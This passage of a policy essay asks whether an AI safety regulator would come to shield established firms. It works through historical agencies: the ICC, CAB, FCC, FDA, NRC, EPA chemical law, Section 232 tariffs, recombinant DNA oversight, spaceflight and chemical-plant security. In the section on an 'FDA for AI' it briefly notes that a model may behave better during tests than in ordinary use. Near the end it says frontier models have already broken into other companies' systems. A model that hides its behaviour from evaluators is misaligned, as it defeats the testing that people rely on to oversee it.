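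Huntington recorded that the railroads, which were losing passengers to airlines, also sought protection. They repeatedly urged Congress to abolish the CAB or give its powers to the ICC, but failed. If they had succeeded, airlines might have had the same trouble as truckers. Having a separate regulator protected the airlines from the railroads, but it also protected the established airlines from other competitors.

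### The FCC and cable television

The Communications Act of 1934 created the FCC to regulate radio, telephone and telegraph services, and the agency later licensed television stations. In the late 1940s, cable companies began bringing television to towns with poor reception by putting a large antenna on a hill and running wires to people's homes. The FCC concluded in 1959 that it had no authority over this business, and Congress did not pass a bill to give it any.

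Broadcasters didn't mind cable while it brought them extra viewers, but they objected when it began to import programs from distant cities. A viewer in San Diego could watch a Los Angeles station, and the San Diego stations feared losing advertising income. The FCC wanted every community to have local television, and worried most about the often-struggling new stations on the UHF band, so in 1966 it asserted authority over all cable systems. It required them to carry local stations, and barred them from bringing distant ones into the 100 largest markets unless they first showed at a hearing that this would serve the public interest.

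The Supreme Court held in 1968 that the FCC could regulate cable where this was "reasonably ancillary" to its work on broadcasting. In 1972 the Court narrowly upheld an FCC rule that required cable systems with more than 3,500 subscribers to produce programs of their own. Chief Justice Warren Burger thought the FCC was straining the limits of its authority, but he voted for the rule because he wanted to give the agency wide latitude until Congress acted.

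Pay channels such as HBO raised a new fear that cable would outbid broadcasters for films and sports, and that viewers would then have to pay for programs they had been watching free. In 1975 the FCC responded in part by banning pay channels from showing most films between three and ten years old. Judge Robb of the federal appeals court in Washington later summarized the stated purpose as preventing the "siphoning" of popular programs from free television. Other rules restricted sports and limited films and sports together to 90% of a pay channel's hours.

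Fifteen lawsuits followed. In *Home Box Office, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), the D.C. Circuit set aside the limits on pay cable. It found that the FCC had no good evidence that siphoning was happening or that it would harm people who relied on free television, and that the rules restricted speech more than their stated purpose required. The FCC's own list of its private contacts with broadcasters, cable companies and others during the rulemaking ran to more than 60 pages, and the court suspected that the final rules were a compromise among the industries rather than the agency's independent judgment. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

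Economists have measured the cost of these rules much less precisely than the cost of airline regulation. About one American household in seven had cable in 1975, and more than half had it by 1990, but some of that growth came from satellites, which made it cheap to send HBO to every system in the country. Stanley Besen and Robert Crandall concluded in *The Deregulation of Cable Television* (1981) that the FCC had slowed cable's growth to protect broadcasters. The FCC repealed its main remaining limits on importing distant stations in 1980, after its own economic inquiry found that cable was doing broadcasters little harm.

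The film rule meets all three conditions for protection set out earlier. It burdened the newcomer, the evidence didn't support the harm the FCC cited, and broadcasters gained. But the FCC also had an honest concern. People who couldn't afford cable, or lived where it wasn't available, might really have lost programs they enjoyed. A future AI regulator could similarly argue that people who can't pay for a chatbot still need free news from local newspapers.

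### How much of this carries over to AI

Critics cite these three agencies because they turned out badly, so the cases can't show how often regulators protect old industries. The cases are more useful for finding out what made the protection possible.

The ICC and the FCC were already regulating the industries that felt threatened. Railroads and broadcasters dealt with their commissions constantly, and could offer political support or withhold cooperation. A frontier safety body would have no such relationship with law firms or schools. If Huntington was right about the ICC, an AI agency whose public support faded after a scare would turn to the companies that were still paying attention and whose help it needed, which would be OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. His theory therefore gives more support to the fear that a regulator would protect leading developers than to Ball's fear about doctors,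 lawyers and teachers.

The old agencies also had legal powers suited to protection. The ICC and the CAB had entry control, and Congress had told both to look after the economic condition of an industry. The FCC controlled who could broadcast, and its duty to serve the public interest was broad enough to include keeping broadcasters in business. Most of the AI bodies that now exist, or that someone has proposed in detail, lack at least one of these features:

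| Body or proposal | Can it keep a new model off the market? | Must it consider an industry's economic health? |
|---|---|---|
| Khanna's planned agency | Yes, by refusing a license to train or deploy | No such duty announced |
| Hassabis's standards body | Yes, once its tests become compulsory | No |
| Energy Department testing bill (2025) | Yes, if the developer refuses to take part | Partly, because it lists harm to competition |
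| FRONTIER Act | Only in an emergency, for 45 or 90 days at a time | No |
| Anthropic's proposed framework | Yes, on limited grounds or through a court | No |
| EU AI Office | It can restrict or recall a model, but developers need no approval to release one | No |
| State frontier laws, and the American and British testing bodies | No | No |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a large developer to file a current disclosure statement and pay a fee before developing or deploying a frontier model. This is a registration rather than a license, because the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. New truckers had to prove that the public needed another truck, but the bill would not require developers to prove that anyone needs their models. It would require licenses for the private organizations that assess developers, so the government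 would control entry into auditing.

The Energy Department bill, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, comes closest to giving a safety program an economic mandate. Its list of "adverse AI incidents" includes loss of control and weaponization, but also serious erosion of competition, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill's text also lists erosion of healthy labor markets. The teachers' union in Ball's story would have many more grounds for argument before an agency with that mandate than before one that considers only mass casualties and billion-dollar damage.

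European law is also open to interpretation. The AI Act defines systemic risk to include harm to "society as a whole", although the code of practice for developers concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The American testing center has "Innovation" in its name, which suggests a different economic purpose, similar to the CAB's duty to promote aviation. That purpose would be more likely to make the center favor AI developers than the industries they harm.

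A narrow statute doesn't guarantee that a regulator's authority will stay narrow. The FCC decided that it lacked authority over cable companies, failed to get it from Congress, and then took it anyway by reading its existing law more broadly. An American agency would find that harder now, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. But judges can only enforce the limits a statute contains, and Congress can change those limits. Congress put trucks under the ICC by passing a new law, and threatened industries could ask it to widen an AI agency's mandate in the same way.

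The railroads also won an exemption from antitrust law in 1948, when Congress overrode Truman's veto and let the ICC shield carriers' joint rate-setting. Huntington found that only one of eleven major antitrust proceedings against ICC-regulated carriers from 1935 to 1948 had used information referred by the ICC. If Congress adopts the antitrust exception in Thomas's plan for a FINRA-style AI body, the ICC's record suggests that the Justice Department should keep its own right to investigate agreements among developers.

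AI companies would be much harder to hold back than the truckers of 1935, most of whom ran small businesses. AI companies are more like HBO, whose owner, Time Inc., could afford a long lawsuit. HBO and its allies defeated the film rule about two years after the FCC adopted it. Truckers waited 45 years for Congress to open their industry, and would-be trunk airlines waited 40. Presidents appointed chairmen who wanted to loosen the rules on trucking and airlines, and Congress eventually abolished the agencies that regulated them. A court and the FCC itself undid most of the restrictions on cable.

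A licensing agency might protect incumbents simply by delaying, without adopting a rule that anyone could challenge. The CAB kept World Airways waiting for six years without deciding anything. Even two years is a long time in AI, where developers replace their best models within months, and a start-up with a new model might go bankrupt after waiting six months.

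## Did agencies created for safety end up favouring established firms?

A safety mandate does not by itself stop an agency from favoring established firms. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved large companies' drugs faster than small companies'. American chemical law let tens of thousands of old substances stay in use while new ones faced screening. A national-security law came to protect steelmakers and later makers of kitchen cabinets. Steelmakers lobbied hard for their tariffs, but lobbying seems to explain very little of the gap in drug approvals.

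### How a neutral drug regulator can favor big companies

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, and big companies tend to wait less. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) showed mathematically that big companies could get faster approval even if the regulator treated every company alike and none had political influence. The shorter wait therefore isn't enough to show capture, though it would count as evidence of capture under George Stigler's advice to infer a regulation's purpose from who gains by it.

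In Carpenter's model, the regulator cares about its reputation for protecting the public. Approving a dangerous drug damages that reputation, and a recall doesn't repair it. Waiting has a downside too, because patients want the drug, but the regulator learns more about the danger with each month of review. It therefore approves a drug only when the estimated danger is low and more waiting would reveal little, so a drug that looks safe on thin evidence has to wait.

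A drug's danger depends partly on how carefully the company develops and makes it. The regulator learns how careful a company is from its earlier drugs, so it begins reviewing a familiar company's next drug with less uncertainty and usually finishes sooner.

Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Two companies submit equally dangerous drugs. One company is new, and the other has nine approved drugs and an average safety record. Throughout the review, the evidence suggests that each drug would harm 4 patients in 100,000, the industry average. If the regulator knew a drug's risk for certain, it would accept up to 5 in 100,000.

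Carpenter measures uncertainty as a variance, which is larger the further the truth may lie from the estimate. Suppose that differences between drugs contribute 1 to the variance and differences between companies contribute another 1. The new company then starts with an uncertainty of 2. Nine approved drugs reduce the company's part to 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, so the familiar company starts at 1.1. If a review starts with uncertainty U, then after t months the uncertainty is

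1 / (1/U + t/12)

where 12 stands for how noisy the evidence is.

Suppose also that the regulator wants a safety margin equal to the square of its remaining uncertainty, a simplification that Carpenter uses in one of his proofs. A drug with an estimated danger of 4 leaves a margin of 5 − 4 = 1, so the regulator approves it once the uncertainty falls to 1.

| Company | Starting uncertainty | Estimated danger at the start | Months to approval |
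|---|---|---|---|
| New | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Nine approved drugs, average record | 1.1 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Nine approved drugs, record 5% worse than average | 1.1 | 4.2 | 2.2 |

The company with the below-average record still gets approval almost four months before the newcomer. It would lose its lead only if its record were about 19% worse than average. In the full model the evidence fluctuates at random, so familiar companies get approval faster on average, but not every time.

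Companies also gain from being first to treat a disease. Suppose 100,000 people have the disease and the first drug helps half of them. Carpenter assumes that those 50,000 stop pressing the regulator for new treatments. A better drug that helps 60% of patients would then help only 30,000 of the people still waiting, so the regulator is under less pressure to approve it quickly. Large companies are more often first because they can afford to enter new markets early. They can also survive a long review better than a start-up with one product and impatient investors.

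By the test set out earlier, extra caution about an unknown company is not protection, because the regulator knows less about the risk. Slower approval of a better second drug comes closer to protection, since the drug is no more dangerous than the first. But nobody in the model is trying to help the incumbent in either case, and shielding the regulator from politics would not remove a newcomer's disadvantage. Carpenter's result also weakens many claims of capture, because a neutral regulator would give big companies an advantage too. Political influence can add to this advantage, so a company that has it gains even more from being early.

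### The evidence from the FDA

Congress strengthened drug regulation in 1962 after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, caused severe birth defects. The new law required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. Congress meant to protect patients, but research that Carpenter cites found that the law reduced innovation more at small companies than at large ones.

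*Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) studied 766 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. After 15 months of review, the FDA had approved over 40% of applications from companies with more than $13.4 billion in sales, but only 15% of those from small companies. The FDA's familiarity with a company, which the researchers measured mainly by counting the company's earlier submissions, accounted for 30% to 55% of the large companies' advantage. Familiarity, early entry and pressure from patients together accounted for as much as 70%.

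The researchers also looked for signs of political influence. Companies that spent more on lobbying did not consistently get faster approvals, and most of the apparent effect vanished once the researchers accounted for earlier submissions. Foreign companies, which can't donate directly to American campaigns, got approval about two months sooner than American ones, and older companies waited longer than younger ones. A captured agency would probably have produced the opposite pattern.

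The evidence on lobbying is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had spending figures only from the late 1990s and applied them to the whole period. Experienced companies may simply write better applications. Carpenter and colleagues think it more likely that the FDA was learning about the companies, but they concede that their evidence doesn't settle this. The effect of early entry disappeared when they allowed for differences between broad categories of disease. Start-ups that ran out of money during clinical trials don't appear in the data, so the study could miss the worst harm to newcomers.

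In medical devices, by contrast, the economist Ariel Stern reported in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) that the first company to bring a new kind of high-risk device to the FDA waited about 7.2 months (34%) longer for approval than those that followed. The delay had little to do with how novel the technology was, and it shrank considerably when the FDA published objective guidelines for that kind of device. Small companies were less likely to go first, probably because they could least afford the wait. Research by the economist Parker Rogers, summarised in a Cato Institute brief, likewise found that lighter device rules helped small and inexperienced companies and could even improve safety.

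Stern's finding suggests a remedy that costs relatively little. A newcomer that knows which tests it must pass depends less on the regulator's trust.

### What carries over to frontier AI

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the FDA's method, which it calls approval regulation, would work for frontier models. The regulator requires tests and can veto a product based on the results. This approach works fairly well for drugs because a molecule stays the same after approval, clinical trials are hard to hide, and doctors know to look for dangers such as liver damage.

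Approval regulation suits frontier models much less well. A customer can change a model's behavior with further training, and thieves can copy a model its developer chose not to release. Testers may not think of the harm that matters, or a model may behave better during tests than in ordinary use. Carpenter and Ezell doubted that the conditions for effective approval regulation existed yet, though they thought better testing and experience with lighter rules might create them.

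Unreliable tests would also make familiarity more valuable. If the evidence in the earlier example were twice as noisy, with 24 instead of 12, the new company would wait 12 months and the familiar one 2.2, so the gap would double to about ten months. An AI regulator with unreliable tests would have to rely on what it knew about the developer's security, record-keeping and honesty, and it would know most about OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A reliable test of whether a model can help design a pathogen would reduce their advantage, because the result wouldn't depend on who made the model.

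Another difficulty is that approval regulation may work only in an industry with few companies, as Carpenter and Ezell tentatively suggest. A regulator has to know who is developing products and whether they are running the required tests, and five developers are much easier to watch than 500. A conscientious official might therefore welcome a concentrated industry regardless of any lobbying by the leading developers, and might see many small developers mainly as an enforcement problem.

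The Cato Institute argued in July 2026 that the White House's reviews of frontier models already amounted to an "FDA for AI", but without public standards for what makes a model too dangerous or safe enough. So far the reviews have mostly delayed leading developers. But if the experience with medical devices is a guide, the same secrecy would hurt a start-up more.

### Nuclear power

Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics thought it was too close to the industry, and in 1974 Congress voted to split it. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and an agency that later became part of the Energy Department took over developing the technology. Congress therefore designed the NRC to resist the industry, and the most common complaint about it since has been that it made new reactors nearly impossible to build.

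The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, counts only two reactors that became operational in nearly 40 years under the old licensing process. Its count evidently leaves out plants with permits from the 1970s, such as the two reactors at Watts Bar in Tennessee, which started up in 1996 and 2016. Even so, the record for new designs is poor. NuScale said it had spent over $500 million preparing the application for its small modular reactor, and it waited about six years for final certification.

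The rules themselves made unfamiliar designs harder to license. The NRC acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built its older regulations around light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water and used in almost every American nuclear plant. A company whose reactor used molten salt had to ask for exemptions from requirements that made no sense for its design. In Carpenter's model, a newcomer has to wait because the regulator knows little about it. At the NRC, the newcomer also had to pay for the time staff spent learning how its reactor worked, at an hourly rate that eventually passed $300.

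Licensing can't be the whole explanation, because utilities lost interest in reactors before the NRC had done much. Electricity demand grew more slowly after the 1973 oil shock, and utilities later canceled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 turned more of the public against nuclear power and led to expensive new requirements. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates, Magdalena Klemun and colleagues found that safety rules explained part of the rise in costs, but low productivity on building sites was also an important cause.

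The strongest evidence that cost mattered comes from companies that got permission to build. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC issued combined licenses, which cover construction and operation, for 14 reactors. Their owners have finished only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, for more than $30 billion. The owners of two others in South Carolina gave up in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. NuScale's first project collapsed in 2023, months after the NRC certified its design, because the expected price of its electricity had risen too far. A faster regulator could have saved these companies some money, but cheap natural gas and bad construction management would still have been problems.

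No incumbent clearly gained much, also. Owners of existing reactors paid for safety changes after Three Mile Island, and each reactor now pays the NRC about $5 million a year in fees. Many of these owners were also the most likely buyers of new designs. A 1980s rule did give them some protection by generally requiring the NRC to show that a safety change to an existing plant is worth its cost. Owners of coal and gas plants probably gained more from the shortage of new reactors, but there is little evidence that they steered the NRC.

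The NRC's record is therefore better evidence that a licensing agency can be too cautious than that it will protect incumbents. That is still a serious concern for a proposal like Ro Khanna's, which would require a license even to train a frontier model.

Congress and the president have since pushed the NRC hard in the other direction. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required it to review applications more efficiently and to prepare for very small reactors, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). The Act also cut the hourly fee for developers of advanced reactors by more than half. In January 2025, the NRC added a role in enabling nuclear technology to its mission statement. In May, an executive order set an 18-month deadline for decisions on reactor construction and operation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the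 Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) listed supporting the domestic nuclear industry among the order's purposes and described a focus on balancing safety against economic and security benefits.

The NRC finished new rules for any type of reactor in March 2026. NEI Magazine reported that NRC officials expect the rules to cut reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of an application. In October the NRC set a schedule meant to resolve most contested license hearings in about a year; earlier hearings often took several years, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). In November it limited its independent safety advisers to novel or especially important issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

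New designs have benefited. Power Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* includes the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor among the milestones the NRC claimed. But the changes partly restore the mix of promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety that Congress tried to end in 1974. They may also favor a new set of companies. Another rule from October lets the NRC build on safety work from reactors that the Energy or War Department has already authorized, so companies in those departments' demonstration programs will probably have a head start over others.

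### Chemicals, cigarettes and grandfathering

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authority over industrial chemicals. The Act let companies go on selling the about 62,000 substances already in commerce without review. A company with a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days before making it, so that the agency could object.

Congress had a practical reason for grandfathering the old chemicals, since nobody could have tested 62,000 substances at once. It also told the EPA not to create unnecessary economic barriers to innovation. But an exemption for old products can keep a dangerous one in use. Suppose a factory buys an old solvent for $10 a kilogram, and a safer one would cost $9.50 to make. If screening the new solvent costs $500,000 and the maker expects to sell 500,000 kilograms, it has to add $1 a kilogram to the price. The factory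 keeps using the more harmful solvent because it is 50 cents cheaper.

In practice the EPA screened new chemicals lightly. Only about 15% of the notices for new chemicals included health or safety test data, according to the GAO, and a company could usually start production if the EPA raised no objection within 90 days. More than 20,000 new chemicals entered commerce over the following four decades. The EPA's larger failure was in regulating existing chemicals. It restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals in that time. In 1989, after ten years of work, it banned most uses of asbestos. Two years later a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the EPA had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome option.

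Makers of old chemicals clearly gained from that standard of proof, and the industry had lobbied to weaken the bill before it passed. The Act protected them much more from EPA regulation than from competition by new chemicals.

In 2016 Congress required the EPA to evaluate old chemicals in order of priority, and dropped the "least burdensome" test. It also required the agency to reach a decision on each new chemical before a company could sell it. The requirement for new chemicals took effect at once, and the GAO later found that the EPA was meeting its 90-day deadline less than 10% of the time. The EPA did not restrict an old chemical under the new evaluation process until 2024, when it banned the remaining form of asbestos in use. For several years, a reform intended to end the special treatment of old chemicals lengthened the wait for new ones while most old ones stayed on sale.

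Tobacco law is closer to the feared case of a regulator protecting an old industry from a substitute. A 2009 law gave the FDA authority over tobacco but let cigarettes already on sale in February 2007 stay on the market without the agency's approval. In 2016 the FDA applied the law to e-cigarettes, nearly all of which were too new for that exemption, and it has since rejected the great majority of applications to sell them. Most experts think e-cigarettes are less harmful than smoking, though their appeal to teenagers gives the FDA a real reason for caution. The 2009 law closely fits Yandle's "Baptists and bootleggers" pattern, because both health groups and Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company, campaigned for it.

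Grandfathering need not be permanent. After 1962 the FDA reviewed more than 3,000 drug products it had approved for safety alone, and found that over 1,000 of them lacked evidence that they worked. It could do this because Congress had applied the new effectiveness standard to old drugs too.

Exempting existing frontier models would matter less than exempting existing chemicals did, because developers replace their best models within months, while a solvent can stay in use for 50 years. Open-weight models are an exception, since copies may circulate indefinitely. An exemption for human professionals would last longer. A regulator that asked whether an AI system ever gives dangerous medical advice, without asking how often doctors do, would be screening the substitute but not the established service. A body limited to catastrophic risk would have no reason to make that comparison, but one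 with authority over medical advice would need a duty to make it.

### When economic welfare counts as security

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962* explains that the Commerce Department investigates, consults the defense secretary and reports to the president within 270 days. One might expect an investigation of steel imports to examine whether the armed forces could get enough steel in a war.

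*19 USC 1862* also requires officials to bear in mind the "close relation of the economic welfare of the Nation" to its security. They must consider the effect of foreign competition on "the economic welfare of individual domestic industries", along with any substantial unemployment. An industry losing sales to imports can therefore present its losses as evidence of a security threat.

For decades presidents used the power rarely, and mostly to restrict oil imports. In March 2018 President Trump used it to put tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminum. The military case for these tariffs was weak. Defense Secretary Jim Mattis had advised that the military needed only about 3% of American production of each metal, and that imports did not stop his department from getting what it needed. The tariffs also covered close allies.

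Lincicome and Manak (2021), trade scholars at the Cato Institute, argued that Section 232, which allows tariffs on national security grounds, had become an excuse for protectionism because it lacks an objective definition of national security. Cato opposes most tariffs, but later events support the prediction that other industries would follow steel. In 2025 the Trump administration used Section 232 to impose tariffs on cars, copper, lumber, upholstered furniture and kitchen cabinets.

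Supporters of the steel tariffs reply that a country can't rebuild a steel industry during a war, so it has to keep one going in peacetime. That argument is reasonable for steel but weak for kitchen cabinets. Even for steel, other American manufacturers bore the cost. Aaron Flaaen and Justin Pierce, economists at the Federal Reserve, found in 2019 that the 2018 tariffs as a whole had reduced manufacturing employment, because foreign retaliation and higher material prices outweighed the gains to protected companies.

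Presidents said openly that they wanted to save steel jobs, and Congress had told them to take jobs into account. Officials therefore did not have to bend the law to impose these tariffs, and steelmakers did not have to capture anyone secretly. Courts have mostly deferred to the president because the statute gives them so little to enforce. Section 232 illustrates the risk of a loosely worded statute better than the risk of an agency losing its independence.

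The wording of an AI statute could matter most for Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which compete with more expensive American models. To ban one under a definition based on 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a safety body would need evidence that the model could help cause a disaster. If the definition resembled the one in Section 232, the body could also cite OpenAI's lost revenue as evidence.

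## Which safety bodies stayed narrow or shrank?

Some American safety programs never came to protect an industry. A federal committee on genetic engineering dropped most of its restrictions as experience showed that the work was safe. Congress barred regulators from writing most safety rules for space passengers, and it let a program that guarded chemical plants against terrorists expire. The country's main accident investigators have never had the power to make rules. Critics who warn about drift seldom mention these cases, though all of them had drawbacks too.

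### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some worried that an altered bacterium might escape from a laboratory and start an epidemic, though nobody had seen this happen. In 1974 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, set up a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, according to *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*. In February 1975 researchers met at Asilomar in California and called for strict precautions until they understood the danger better. Individual scientists, not a government, organized the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

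NIH turned the Asilomar principles into guidelines in 1976. They don't have the force of regulation, but a university that accepts federal money for recombinant DNA research has to follow them in all such research, including privately funded projects. Members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the research directly. None passed, partly because the guidelines seemed to be working, according to *Innovation in biosafety oversight*.

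The restrictions then loosened as evidence came in. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* describes how NIH exempted some types of experiment, cut duplicate reviews and handed more decisions to local committees. By 1982 laboratory work had proved generally safe, and the national committee was running out of work.

This was much like the idle office in Dean Ball's story about SB 1047, and the committee did take on new work. A 1982 report, *Splicing Life*, suggested that it review experiments that put DNA into human patients. The committee agreed in April 1983 to help NIH respond, and a working group recommended that it accept the role, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*. The committee reviewed its first gene therapy trial in 1989. Its purpose had moved from preventing epidemics to protecting patients, which is a kind of drift, but no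 established industry gained from it.

The committee would have been of little use to an industry that wanted protection, because it oversaw how researchers worked, while the FDA decided which drugs companies could sell. The most obvious incumbent, Eli Lilly, dominated the American market for insulin from pigs and cattle. Instead of fighting genetically engineered insulin, it made a deal with the start-up Genentech and won approval to sell the new product in 1982. Scientists who worked under the guidelines also sat on the committee, so they knew which rules had become pointless and wanted them removed. Self-interested experts might have relaxed the rules even if the danger had been real, but decades of experience suggest that they were right to relax them.

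An opponent of the technology could still use the committee's procedures to cause delay. In 1984 a federal judge stopped University of California scientists from spraying plants with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage. NIH had approved the test on the committee's advice, but the activist Jeremy Rifkin and his allies persuaded the judge that the agency had not properly studied the environmental effects. Rifkin wasn't acting for any industry, but a threatened industry could bring the same kind of lawsuit against an AI safety body that approved models.

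The committee's role in gene therapy shrank as well. In 1995 NIH and the FDA began deciding together which trials needed its review. In 1999 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania, and NIH learned that researchers running similar trials had failed to report many serious side effects to it promptly. Scrutiny increased for a while. After another decade of research, an expert panel recommended that the committee review only truly novel trials, and NIH adopted that policy in 2016. In 2019 NIH ended the committee's role in reviewing trials, renamed it, and gave it a broader brief to advise on emerging biotechnology. NIH (2019) explained that the committee's reviews had come to duplicate those of the FDA and local boards.

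Young, writing for clinicians, reported that NIH was also closing its national database of gene transfer studies in 2019. This was a loss, because a local board sees only the trials at its own hospital and, without shared records, may not notice the same side effect elsewhere. But some old precautions lasted too long. Enama, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *Update on policy change proposal to end Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) review*, counted more than 100 local biosafety reviews of one federal center's HIV vaccines in ten years. NIH still required such reviews for another experimental vaccine that researchers had been giving to people for over 20 years.

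This is the nearest precedent for a frontier safety body, because scientists created it to prevent a catastrophe that was still speculative. It shows that such a body can give up powers when the fear behind it fades. But it relaxed its rules because thousands of laboratories did the experiments and no epidemic followed. Frontier models have already broken into other companies' systems, so an AI body would have less reason to relax. NIH could also make its rules a condition of research grants, which the leading AI developers don't depend on.

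### Commercial human spaceflight

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses private space launches and must protect people on the ground. In 2004 Congress barred it for eight years, with a few exceptions, from making rules to protect the people on board. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* explains that Congress wanted the young industry to develop with fewer burdens during this "learning period". Passengers fly under informed consent, which means the company tells them the risks and they accept them in writing.

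Congress has extended the limit several times, from eight years to more than twenty, and it now expires on January 1, 2028, according to the FAA's *Human Space Flight*. The advocacy group Alliance for Space Development asks for at least another eight years in *Extend the Learning Period and Preserve Informed Consent*.

The FAA had almost no power over the safety of space passengers, so it could hardly have used that power to protect an old industry. It also had little reason to, because space tourism doesn't take many customers from any established business. The case is therefore good evidence that Congress can keep an agency out of a subject for decades, but weak evidence about how an agency behaves under pressure from incumbents.

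If the limit does expire, the leading space companies are the most likely to benefit from new rules. In 2023 the FAA formed a 25-member committee to consider possible regulations, with representatives of SpaceX, Blue Origin, Boeing and Virgin Galactic among its members, according to Flying's *FAA Readies to Regulate Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*. Rules based on their vehicles might fit a later company's different design as badly as the nuclear regulator's old rules fit molten-salt reactors.

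Passengers have so far suffered little harm from the lack of rules. As of May 2025, no commercial flight had killed a passenger, a government astronaut or a member of the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*. A 2014 test flight of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo killed one crew member and injured another.

That record is less reassuring than it sounds because there have been so few flights. GAO counted 38 commercial space operations with people on board from 2018 to 2023. Even if one flight in 100 ended in a fatal accident, an appalling rate for an airline, the chance of 38 flights without one would be 0.99³⁸, or about 68%. An agency that can't regulate also has little reason to hire staff for it. The FAA was still recruiting people for this work in 2024, twenty years after Congress first postponed the rules.

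The 2004 law lets the FAA protect bystanders but relies on informed consent for passengers, who choose to buy a ticket to space. Informed consent can't justify the risk of a pandemic, because the victims, like bystanders, would never have agreed to it. A frontier AI law could make a similar division by letting the safety body act against mass-casualty risks and forbidding it to make rules about bad legal or medical advice.

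### Chemical plant security

In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security set up a program to keep terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or blowing them up where they were stored. GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026) reports that the program classed about 3,200 of some 45,000 facilities with hazardous chemicals (7%) as high-risk, based mainly on the amounts and concentrations of particular chemicals they held. Only these facilities had to meet the program's 18 security standards, and their owners could choose how. Inspectors checked the results, and the program compared employees' names with the government's terrorist watchlist.

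Congress had to keep renewing the program, and in July 2023 it failed to. The House had voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, but the bill stalled in the Senate, where Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) quotes his complaint that the rules created "unsurmountable barriers to entry" for companies that could not afford to comply. He also said the rules duplicated other agencies' work. He had a point about duplication. A 2021 GAO review found some overlapping requirements in six of eight other federal programs, but it also found gaps where no program applied.

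Paul made the familiar argument that safety rules protect large companies, and the large companies did want the program renewed. Quartz's *The US government is eager to restore powers* quoted a security director at Brenntag, a chemical distributor with 17,500 employees, who praised the program. He said Brenntag would keep its security plans anyway but worried that companies under financial pressure might not. He may have been concerned about unguarded chemicals at other companies, or wanted competitors to bear the same costs, and quite possibly both. The distributors' trade association complained that the lapse left plants to face security threats "on their own", according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*.

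The main rules probably don't count as protecting incumbents under the earlier test, because the risk that someone could steal the ingredients of a large bomb is a reason to require fences, alarms and background checks. Requirements that duplicated another agency's are harder to defend. There is little public evidence that the program kept any company out of the business. It stayed narrow mainly because its powers depended on a list of chemicals and quantities and didn't cover which products a company could sell. An established manufacturer couldn't have used it to stop a rival with a better solvent unless the rival was storing something explosive or toxic.

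The aftermath of the lapse shows how quickly a government can lose expertise. Owners of high-risk plants now decide how much security they need. Officials at the cybersecurity agency that ran the program told GAO that they had not assessed the effects, and auditors could no longer readily review the old inspection records in the form they were kept. The agency had 214 people working on chemical security at the end of September 2024 and 52 a year later. The lapse alone doesn't explain this drop, because 96% of the posts were still filled more than a year after it. Most of the staff left during the personnel cuts of 2025.

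Companies miss the program's watchlist checks most. The program vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list. The checks cost the government roughly $500,000 a year for eight years, or about $300,000 per match. A match doesn't prove that someone was planning an attack, so it is hard to say whether the checks were good value. But one attack on a chemical plant could cost far more than the $4 million spent on them. Companies can't do the checks themselves because they have no access to the list. GAO recommended that the department offer voluntary vetting. The department refused in August 2026, noting that the law behind the old program had expired.

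Renewal now looks unlikely. Around the end of 2024, Coyle predicted in *CFATS is Dead* that Congress would never renew the program, because Paul was about to chair the responsible Senate committee. Expiry dates are a usual remedy for drift, but this one let a small minority end a program that almost the entire House wanted to keep.

### Accident investigation without the power to make rules

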